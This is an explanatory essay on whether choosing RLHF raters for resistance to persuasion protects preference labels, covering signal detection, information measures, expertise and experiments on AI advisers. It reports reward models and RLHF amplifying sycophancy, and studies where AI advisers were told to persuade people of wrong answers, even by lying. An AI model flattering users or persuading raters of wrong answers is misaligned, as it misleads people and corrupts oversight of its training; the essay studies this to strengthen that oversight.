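# Who Is Persuaded by AI, and Could Choosing Raters by Resistance Protect Preference Labels?

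## What makes a rater's judgement informative?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its output. Developers pay raters to read two answers to the same question and record which is better. Each record is a preference label, and developers use large numbers of them to steer the model towards answers that raters approve of. The method suits qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or clarity.

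Training on preference labels depends on raters noticing which answer is better. A rater who finds a wrong answer convincing will record it as the better one, and the developers will then reward the model for producing it. AI-written arguments persuade some people more easily than others, so a developer could try hiring raters who are hard to persuade, or giving their labels more weight. Whether that would protect the training depends on how informative a label is in the first place.

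### From a label to a training target

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. First, developers train a language model to answer users' questions. Second, they collect preference labels and fit another model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. When several raters judge the same pair of answers, developers combine the judgements before fitting the reward model, for example by majority vote.

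The reward model gives each answer a single score, r. Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer i to answer j depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j))

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Both answers in a pair may well be wrong.

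Suppose that 60 of every 100 raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain right one. The best-fitting scores then put the wrong answer ahead by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Hiring a thousand more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the general point about a different source of error, the strain that distressing work puts on raters. Independent errors that scatter around a stable judgement average out as labels accumulate, but errors in the same direction remain. The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, and nobody has yet shown how large the effect of strain is, but the reasoning about averages applies to persuasion whatever the size of that effect.

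The final step can make the lean worse. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised version of training in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 20% of the time and the right one 80%, and a modest lean among raters gives the wrong answer a score 0.41 higher. Each unit of β then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5. At β = 5, those odds have risen from 1 to 4 to nearly 2 to 1, and the model gives the wrong answer about 65% of the time. Real training is messier, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, because developers have finite data and models have limited capacity.

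They also looked for the effect in publicly available reward models, focusing on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is mistaken. For each prompt containing a user's error, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, agreement with the error rose on those prompts and fell on the others, so selection amplified both the correct and the mistaken preferences of the reward models.

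Sycophancy is a narrower fault than persuasiveness because it works by telling people what they already think, whereas a wrong answer can also change their minds. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that, when people got no feedback on their answers, a consistently wrong AI adviser persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for a consistently right one. Raters usually aren't told the correct answer after each label either.

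All of this applies more to some parts of a model's training than to others. Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a larger process that now includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. AI models also do some of the judging, but outsiders do not know how much. Raters matter most where no program can check the answer, which is also where persuasive errors are hardest to catch.

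### Four traits that might set raters apart

Studies of who is persuaded by an argument often examine the same few traits, and four of them matter for choosing raters. The most obvious is prior knowledge of the subject. Researchers measure it with test questions or by asking people to state their own expertise, as Jones and colleagues did in a survey at the end of their experiments. Another trait is cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a tempting wrong answer. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures it with short trick problems. The best-known problem asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is ten.

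Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire that asks people how well statements about liking hard problems describe them. Trust in AI, the disposition to treat AI outputs as dependable, is also self-reported. Self-reports are a weaker basis for a hiring decision than trick problems or knowledge tests, which measure what a person can do.

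### Resistance is not discernment

Resistance is how rarely arguments, right or wrong, persuade a person. Discernment is how much more often the person accepts right arguments than wrong ones. The two are easy to confuse because an experiment that shows people only wrong arguments cannot separate them. In such an experiment, someone who recognizes that the arguments are wrong gets the same score as someone who ignores all arguments.

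Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, keeps the two apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who check AI outputs for errors and unfairness. It needs two numbers for each rater: the share of right arguments the rater accepts and the share of wrong ones. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then

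d′ = z(share of right arguments accepted) − z(share of wrong arguments accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right arguments accepted) + z(share of wrong arguments accepted)]

One way to picture this is that every argument strikes the rater as more or less convincing, and right arguments strike harder on average. The measure of discernment, d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread around them. The threshold, c, is where the rater draws the line between accepting and rejecting. A negative c means the rater leans towards accepting and a positive c towards rejecting. (The sign depends on which response a researcher counts as positive. *Misinformation effects in an online sample* uses the convention given here, but other studies reverse it.)

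Consider three raters who each judge a long run of arguments, half of them right.

| Rater | Right arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | d′ | c | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 65% |
| B | 50% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.42 | 65% |
| C | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 | 80% |

For A, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(60%) is 0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.03. For B the z-scores are 0 and −0.84, which give 0.84, and for C they are 1.04 and −0.67, which give 1.71. A manager who ranked the raters only by how often wrong arguments fooled them would put B first, at 20%, and A last, at 60%. Ranking them by discernment puts C first and B last.

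The gap between A and B is small. Both accept right arguments 30 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and both are correct 65% of the time. A has the higher d′ because a 30-point difference counts for more near the end of the scale than in the middle. It is safer to conclude that B's far greater resistance has not improved B's discernment, because B also rejects half the right arguments. A rater who rejected every argument would be perfectly resistant but have no discernment.

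Participants in *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* resembled B. They correctly identified 47.2% of true news items and 79.2% of false ones, so they accepted about 21% of the false items. The study reports a d′ of 0.33, while applying the formula to its two averages gives about 0.74. Both figures are rough because each person judged only four true and two false items, but both are low for people who identified nearly 80% of the false news.

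Discernment and the acceptance threshold also relate differently to people's traits. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025) measured 15 traits and asked participants to judge true and false statements, about politics in one study and COVID-19 vaccines in the other. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test showed higher discernment. Differences in the acceptance threshold explained a considerable part of who believed false statements, yet none of the 15 traits robustly predicted that threshold. They also measured a separate source of error, myside bias, in which people set a lower threshold for claims that suit their views. Judging short factual statements is very different from judging a tailored argument by an AI model, so these results are a starting point at best.

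A stricter threshold can still help when raters accept too much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that when people checked labels an AI system had already filled in, those with a more negative attitude to AI corrected the labels more often, including some that needed no correction. People with a favourable attitude left more errors uncorrected, and the sceptics were more accurate overall. Rater A could also gain from being stricter. If A moved to a neutral threshold of c = 0 without becoming any more discerning, A would accept about 70% of right arguments and 30% of wrong ones and would be correct 70% of the time. Becoming stricter than that would make A less accurate again.

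*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that judges can become too suspicious of sound work, although its judges were AI models, not people. Five models reviewed restaurant recommendations on 19 tasks, and the researchers varied how much detail each recommendation included about how the recommender had checked its own work. The judges caught nearly every planted error regardless, but longer accounts of the checking made some of them more suspicious of correct recommendations. The most susceptible judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one.

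### How much a label tells the developer

A label is useful to the extent that it reduces uncertainty about which answers are right. Information theory has a measure for this, mutual information, and Benish (2020), in *A Review of the Application of Information Theory to Clinical Diagnostic Testing*, applies it to a problem of the same shape: how much a test result tells a doctor about whether a patient has a disease. Replace the disease with the truth of an argument and the test result with the rater's label:

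information = H(label) − H(label, given the truth)

H is entropy, which is uncertainty measured in bits. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it equals −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 bits for a certain outcome.

When right and wrong arguments are equally common, A accepts 75% of them, so A's label has an entropy of 0.811 bits. If the developer already knew whether the argument was right, less uncertainty about the label would remain. A accepts 90% of right arguments, which leaves 0.469 bits, and 60% of wrong ones, which leaves 0.971, for an average of 0.720. The difference between 0.811 and 0.720 is how much the developer learns from A's label about whether the argument is right, about 0.09 bits out of a possible 1. The same calculation gives 0.07 bits for B and 0.28 for C. Matching one label from C would take at least four from raters like A,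 and those four raters would have to make their mistakes independently.

Moving A's threshold to neutral, as above, would raise the information in A's labels only from 0.09 to 0.11 bits. Most of the gap between A and C comes from discernment, and more caution won't close it. Too much caution can also make verdicts less informative. Suppose a judge catches every planted error, as the suspicious AI judges of Chen and colleagues nearly did. If it wrongly rejects 58% of sound work, each verdict carries about 0.25 bits. If it wrongly rejects 96%, each verdict carries only 0.02 bits, because the judge rejects nearly everything, whether sound or flawed.

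These values depend on the mix of cases, as Benish stresses for diseases. If only one argument in five is right, A's labels carry 0.054 bits and B's carry 0.049. If four in five are right, the figures are 0.065 and 0.045. A's labels remain more informative in both cases, but the margin grows from 0.005 to 0.020 bits.

Mutual information also doesn't distinguish a rater who is usually right from one who is usually wrong. A rater who accepted 10% of right arguments and 90% of wrong ones would give a developer who knew to reverse the labels 0.53 bits per label, more than C. A reward model trained on the unreversed labels would learn the rater's errors. A high information score therefore counts in a rater's favour only if their d′ is positive.

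In the examples so far, a rater could reject an argument outright. In a strict comparison of two answers, the format RLHF uses most, a rater must choose between a right answer and a wrong one and cannot reject both, so general suspicion like B's does not help. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the share of correct choices then depends only on d′, and is 77% for A, 72% for B and 89% for C.

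All of this assumes that there is a truth for labels to carry information about. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Measuring a label by its information about the truth fits the evidence role. If a developer consults raters because a representative group should have a say in how a model behaves, then picking them for their discernment defeats the purpose, even if it makes the labels more accurate.

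Where raters serve as evidence, developers need to test whether any proposed filter raises discernment or only resistance. This requires gold items, which are test items whose right answer the developer already knows. The items have to include persuasive arguments for right answers as well as for wrong ones.

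## Does knowing the subject protect people from a wrong AI?

Expertise, confidence and being right protect people from persuasive wrong answers to very different degrees. Raters who know a subject can check an argument against what they know, so hiring them seems like the simplest defence. But people can be well trained in a field and still have no idea about a particular question, and they can feel sure of an answer that is wrong.

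### Five conversations with an adviser

The four experiments by Jones and colleagues began with 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The researchers wanted questions that people tend to get wrong. One asks whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while the canoe carries it, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial group of 90 students, 19% got this right, and the group averaged 47% over all 30 questions, slightly worse than guessing at random.

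Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again. The researchers gave the adviser a right or wrong answer to argue for, told it to be as persuasive as it could, and allowed it to lie. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The fourth compared the later GPT-5 with human participants acting as advisers.

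In the first four conversations, the adviser built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded persuader success, the share of trials in which the participant ended up giving the adviser's answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after every conversation and others never did.

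| Experiment | Question in the fifth conversation | Feedback | Persuader success after four right answers | Persuader success after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | 48% |

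When people received feedback, they relied less on an adviser that had misled them, although most still followed it in the first experiment. Without feedback, the adviser's track record had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it. In the third experiment, the adviser's last argument was always wrong, so the 38% and 48% are both rates at which people gave up a correct answer they had been sure of. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (p = .35).

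During the first four conversations of the third experiment, GPT-4.5 changed the minds of participants without feedback 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Although they rejected some of its wrong arguments, they were no warier of it in the fifth conversation. Raters may not become warier after a run of wrong answers from a model either.

In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%. In the fifth conversation, the human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when their answer was right and 33% when it was wrong, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, though the narrower gap for GPT-5 might mean that a stronger persuader depends less on being right.

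### Being an expert, being sure and being right

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability had answered more of the original questions in that field correctly, and with more confidence. But across the three fields together, Jones and colleagues found no reliable link between self-rated expertise and resistance to persuasion (p = .40, meaning that chance alone would produce a link at least this strong in 40% of samples). In probability, the self-described experts were, if anything, easier to persuade.

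Knowledge may still be useful despite this result. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments included few real experts. The ratings were also a poor guide to who knew the answers. Each step up the rating scale was associated with an estimated increase of 0.07 in the log-odds of a correct answer, which would lift a person from 49% correct to about 51%. The analysis also measured resistance, so it could have missed an advantage in discernment.

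Confidence in the particular answer was more informative about who was persuaded. On the confidence scale, 0% means having no idea which of the two answers is right, so someone at 50% is already leaning clearly one way. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which a model disagreed with the participant and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Among people who started with the right answer, the predicted rate of successful persuasion fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90%. Among people who started with the wrong answer, it fell from 83% to 77%, a drop that could be due to chance.

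The adviser always disagreed, so people who started out right heard a wrong argument and people who started out wrong heard a right one. Their acceptance rates therefore show how well they told right arguments from wrong ones, which d′ measures. At 50% confidence, people accepted 83% of right arguments and 82% of wrong ones, for a d′ of 0.04. At 90% confidence, they accepted 77% and 60%, for a d′ of 0.49. If right and wrong arguments were equally common, a confident person's decision to accept or reject an argument would give about 0.02 bits of information about whether it was right, and a less confident person's would give almost none. These figures compare different people answering different questions, so they describe the group and not any one person's ability.

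Knowing the subject seems to protect people by letting them check the AI's argument, which they can't do if it gives no reasons. In the third experiment, some participants got only a one-line hint that stated the supposed answer without reasons. Among those who got no feedback, wrong hints in the first four rounds succeeded slightly more often than right ones (32% versus 25%).

Selecting raters for their confidence would be a mistake, though, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Among 100 people that sure of their answers to questions like these, about 55 would start out right. If a model then argued for the wrong answer and persuaded 60% of those 55, only 22 would still be right, assuming that nobody who already agreed with the model changed their answer.

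The problem is worse on hard items, because raters are usually unsure about them. Only 21% of the participants' original answers reached 90% confidence. When people were less confident, a model could move them about as easily towards a wrong answer as towards a right one, so a label collected from an unsure rater mostly reflects what the model argued for. Ikeda (2024), cited in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), likewise found that people with less confidence in their own decisions were more open to a language model's advice.

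Raters may not notice that an item is hard for them once they have read a fluent answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked more than 3,000 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They picked details that their AI model nearly always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer. In the first experiment, people left 36% of the questions unanswered without the AI and 6% with it. Across the experiments, where accuracy carried no reward, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to the AI raised the average from 30 to 76 out of 100. People with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

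Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen unasked, much as a model's output appears to a rater. Paying ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one raised the share correct from 7% to 14%, about half the share people got right with no AI. For a developer who wants to use confidence as a signal, it also matters when confidence is measured. Jones and colleagues recorded it before people received advice, when it still reflected what they knew. A confidence rating collected afterwards would partly measure how convincing the model had been.

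### Why a little knowledge could leave people more exposed

In the late 1960s the psychologist William McGuire proposed a model of persuasion, often called the reception-yielding model, that predicts trouble for people in the middle. An argument has to get through two stages. The person must take it in, which means attending to it and understanding it, and must then yield to it:

chance of persuasion = chance of taking in the argument × chance of yielding to it

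Knowledge pushes the two factors in opposite directions. People who know more can follow more arguments, but they also have more reasons to reject a wrong one. The numbers below are invented to show the effect, on the assumption that everyone yields to 80% of the right arguments they take in.

| Knowledge | Takes in the argument | Yields to a wrong argument, once taken in | Persuaded by a wrong argument | Persuaded by a right argument |
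|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 30% | 80% | 24% | 24% |
| Moderate | 70% | 60% | 42% | 56% |
| Expert | 95% | 20% | 19% | 76% |

People with moderate knowledge of the subject accept wrong arguments 42% of the time, more often than people who know less or more. Yet they are better raters than novices, because they accept right arguments 14 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while novices accept both equally often.

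The hump depends on novices failing to follow the argument, and language models are good at making arguments easy to follow. Suppose 90% of novices, 95% of the moderately knowledgeable and 98% of experts understand a plainly written explanation. If the rates of yielding stay the same, a wrong argument now persuades 72%, 57% and 20% of these groups, which makes novices the most exposed.

A simple version of the algebra shows where the change happens. Put knowledge on a scale k from 0 to 1 and let the chance of yielding to a wrong argument be 1 − k. Let the chance of taking it in rise in a straight line from a, the share of arguments that a complete novice can follow, up to 1. Then

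chance of being misled = [a + (1 − a)k] × (1 − k)

Exposure is highest at k = (1 − 2a) / (2(1 − a)). If novices can follow no arguments, a is 0 and the most exposed people are in the middle of the scale. If novices can follow a quarter of arguments, the peak is a third of the way up. Once they can follow half, the peak is at the bottom of the scale, and every increase in knowledge helps.

The evidence for the upside-down U is mixed, and much of it concerns traits other than knowledge. In a 1992 meta-analysis, Nancy Rhodes and Wendy Wood found that people with moderate self-esteem were more susceptible than those with low or high self-esteem. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) still cites this result. For intelligence, which is closer to knowledge, they found that susceptibility fell as intelligence rose. The political scientist John Zaller built a similar two-stage account of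 public opinion and measured people's political awareness with factual questions. He found that moderately aware citizens changed their views most on some issues, but that the pattern depended on how intense the messages were. When a message was intense enough to reach nearly everyone, the least aware moved most, as the algebra would suggest.

The expertise ratings in the experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 can't settle whether knowing the subject protects people. A test for a steady rise or fall in persuasion would miss a peak at intermediate expertise, and so few participants were advanced that there is little data at the level where resistance should increase.

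### Professionals who get wrong advice

Medicine offers a better test, because researchers can compare trainees with specialists on cases where the diagnosis is known. Two studies each tested radiologists at three levels of experience. In the first, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In the second, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with AI markings and once without. In half the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

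| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly with right advice | Mammograms rated correctly with wrong advice | Healthy vessels rated certainly clear without AI | The same vessels with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Middle | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both studies, wrong AI advice hurt the least experienced readers most and the most experienced least, with no peak in the middle group. McGuire's model predicts this pattern when everyone can take in the message, and even a first-year trainee can take in a coloured mark on a scan.

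In the mammogram study, experience also made readers better at telling good advice from bad, without making them more likely to reject good advice. When the advice was right, a correct rating meant agreeing with it, and all three groups did so about equally often. When the advice was wrong, readers who followed it gave a wrong rating, so their share of wrong ratings is an upper limit on how often they followed it. The least experienced readers accepted about 80% of right suggestions and at most 80% of wrong ones, so their discernment (d′) could have been as low as zero. The most experienced accepted 82% of right suggestions and at most 55% of wrong ones, for a d′ of at least 0.8.

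Even so, the experts did much worse when the advice was wrong, rating fewer than half of those mammograms correctly. The starting figures of about 80% are for accuracy with correct advice, as *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear, so the study doesn't show how well the same readers would have done alone. The researchers also chose the rate of wrong suggestions, 12 in 40. Kim and colleagues did measure readers working alone, but they had only three at each level of experience, so their finding that the most experienced were unmoved rests on three people.

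Trainees also gained from the AI when it was right. In the aneurysm study, the least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the AI's help. The share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, though this change was not statistically significant. They followed the AI's markings whether they were right or wrong, and on balance they benefited. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 28 doctors who received lists of possible diagnoses from a language model. The lists improved the accuracy of the less experienced doctors and made no significant difference to specialists. When the right diagnosis was missing from the list, doctors often failed to improve and sometimes got worse.

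In earlier research reviewed in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026), experts discounted even good recommendations, while novices followed poor ones. Experienced radiologists, for example, were more likely to ignore correct AI advice, particularly when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Such experts resemble the sceptical rater B in the earlier example, who rejected most wrong arguments but also half the right ones. The experienced mammogram readers showed no sign of this problem, but a developer can't assume that every expert is like them.

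Most other comparisons suggest that experience helps, though by varying amounts. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI output lowered students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. But a pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found no significant difference in errors between more and less experienced readers. A pilot can easily miss a real difference, but this result is a reason not to expect a large effect everywhere.

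Most of these trials used AI findings or short suggestions with little argument. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to what raters read in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, most with a diagnosis from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning adopted it about 30% of the time. When they saw a ranked list of five candidates, they adopted a wrong first choice 63–80% of the time. When GPT-4 was right, they followed the step-by-step version in over 90% of cases and the list in 75–88%.

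Some of this gap may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in different formats. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning was about the same for radiologists with more and less than 12 years in the field, and for generalists and specialists. Spitzer and colleagues reported these comparisons only for overall accuracy, not separately for wrong advice, so it's unclear whether the more experienced radiologists were harder to mislead. The results do suggest that visible reasoning gives a knowledgeable reader something to check, as the conversations did in the experiments with GPT-4.5. But GPT-4's reasoning wasn't meant to deceive anyone, and errors might be harder to spot in reasoning written to persuade.

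Training people about AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, against 90.5% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound suggestions, the planted errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points on the other three. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the damage.

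### Claimed knowledge and tested knowledge

The medical studies and the reasoning experiments seem to give different results on expertise, possibly because they measured it differently. Students in the reasoning experiments rated their own expertise in whole fields, but a person can do well in a physics course without ever thinking about rocks in canoes. Kim and colleagues grouped radiologists by formal qualifications. The middle group were certified radiologists, and the top group were certified neuroradiologists, who specialise in the kind of scan used in the study. False findings still swayed the middle group somewhat. With three readers in each group, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that knowledge protects people mainly on the questions it covers.

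Self-ratings give some indication of what people know. In *ExPerT* (2026), which adapts a language model's answers to the user's level, participants rated their expertise in a subject and took a nine-question quiz on it. In chemistry, self-described novices averaged 5.1 correct answers, and those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3. However, the groups with the highest self-ratings were small, and averages don't identify the individuals who overrate themselves, whom a developer most needs to find. Applicants also have a reason to inflate their ratings when those ratings decide who gets paid work.

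A developer could avoid that problem by quizzing raters on the topic, or by asking them to answer each question before they read the model's output. The second method comes closer to measuring what mattered in the experiments, which was whether the person already had the right answer and was sure of it. But it takes more of the rater's time, and it works only when someone can check the rater's answer. Otherwise, the developer would know how sure each rater was, but not whether they had good reason to be.

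## Does a taste or talent for careful thinking protect people?

Knowledge seems to protect people mainly on the questions it covers, and no developer can hire a specialist for every question a model might answer. A developer could instead look for raters who check arguments on any subject, because they enjoy thinking or are good at it. Researchers call the enjoyment need for cognition, and they measure the ability with tests of cognitive reflection or of fluid intelligence, which is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge.

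### Two routes to persuasion

The best-known account of how thinking affects persuasion is the elaboration likelihood model, from Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986). Elaboration here means how carefully a person thinks about the arguments in a message. Suppose the US Treasury Secretary proposes a tax reform. One listener might recalculate her own taxes under the new rules and list the points for and against. Another might accept the plan because the Secretary seems credible. Working through the arguments is the central route to persuasion, and relying on a cue such as credibility is the peripheral route. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

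How carefully people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. Need for cognition supplies motivation, and knowledge of the topic supplies ability. Someone with motivation but no ability may still have to rely on cues, so enjoying hard thinking won't help a rater much with an answer about tax law if they don't know the subject. As people think harder, the quality of the arguments matters more to them and the cues matter less. People with a high need for cognition should therefore find strong arguments more persuasive than others do, and weak arguments less persuasive.

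Petty and Cacioppo counted an argument as strong if it mostly produced favourable thoughts in people who considered it carefully. This definition is a problem for anyone choosing raters, because a wrong argument without a visible flaw counts as strong. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* criticises their experiments for mixing up an argument's strength with its valence, roughly whether it promises something desirable, which is also different from whether it is true.

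A little algebra shows what follows. Let e be the chance that a person works through an argument, s the chance that the argument convinces someone who does, and u the chance that a person accepts it on cues alone, such as fluent writing. Then

chance of accepting = e × s + (1 − e) × u

More thinking makes an argument more persuasive if s is greater than u, and less persuasive if s is smaller. The table uses invented numbers, with u at 60% throughout.

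| Need for cognition | Right argument (s = 90%) | Weak wrong argument (s = 20%) | Well-made wrong argument (s = 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (e = 30%) | 69% | 48% | 66% |
| High (e = 80%) | 84% | 28% | 76% |

People who enjoy thinking reject far more of the weak wrong arguments than other people do, but they accept more of the well-made wrong ones. They are still slightly better raters when the wrong arguments are well made, because they accept right arguments 8 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 3 points for other people. If right and wrong arguments carry the same cues, this gap equals e multiplied by the difference between their values of s. Once a model can make wrong arguments as convincing as right ones, that difference is zero, and raters can't tell the two apart however carefully they think.

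The direction of the effect could therefore vary between studies, and it does. Jones and colleagues found that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to persuade, while a study called Talk2AI found that they were easier to persuade.

Need for cognition has only a small effect even when humans wrote the arguments. An experiment in 1983 found that argument quality mattered more to people with a high need for cognition, as predicted, but a large replication, Many Labs 3, did not. Its 2,365 participants found strong arguments more compelling than weak ones, but need for cognition did not reliably change the size of that difference, according to FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a database of replications. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried a revised procedure with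 1,219 people in nine places and did find the predicted pattern. The effect (f² = 0.025) accounted for at most 2.4% of the variation in how far the arguments persuaded people. Critics also say the theory behind these experiments is difficult to refute, because researchers usually infer how hard people thought from how much argument quality affected them, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

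The central route also depends on people answering an argument in their heads, which they may do less when the argument comes from an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew their partner was an AI argued back less, and the conversation changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade, so participants may have seen little point in arguing. Raters know they are reading a model's output, so even those who like thinking may not bother to dispute it.

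### An assistant that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether a taste or talent for careful thinking protects people when an AI assistant misleads them. They gave people seven trick problems like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants worked alone, while others could choose to consult GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made the assistant give the correct answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. The data came from 1,372 people across three experiments and a small online replication.

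In Study 1, which had 359 participants in a university laboratory, people working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on only about half the problems, so these averages understate its effect when they did. After consulting the assistant, participants gave its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of 0.62, lower than that of either weaker rater in the earlier example.

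Raters always read the output, so the results for participants who consulted the assistant are more relevant to them. If participants who left the chat closed did as well as people working alone, those who opened it and got a wrong answer solved only about 19% of the problems. Similarly, among Study 2 participants who had no time limit and used the assistant at least twice, accuracy was 80.0% with right advice and 20.4% with wrong advice.

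Having the assistant also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with "offloading", where a person hands over part of a task, such as a calculation, but stays in charge of the reasoning.

### Skipping the AI and seeing through it

After the problems, participants answered five questions about need for cognition and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. According to the abstract, people who scored low on these measures surrendered more. Both traits predict better scores when the assistant is wrong, but a person can score better either by rejecting its advice or by never asking for it.

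The table separates these. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds of something change, here for each standard deviation a person scores above the average. (A person one standard deviation above average outscores about 84% of people.)

| Outcome | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the assistant, Study 1 | 0.65 | 0.70 (not significant) |
| Solving the problem when the assistant was wrong, Study 1 | 1.86 | 1.96 |
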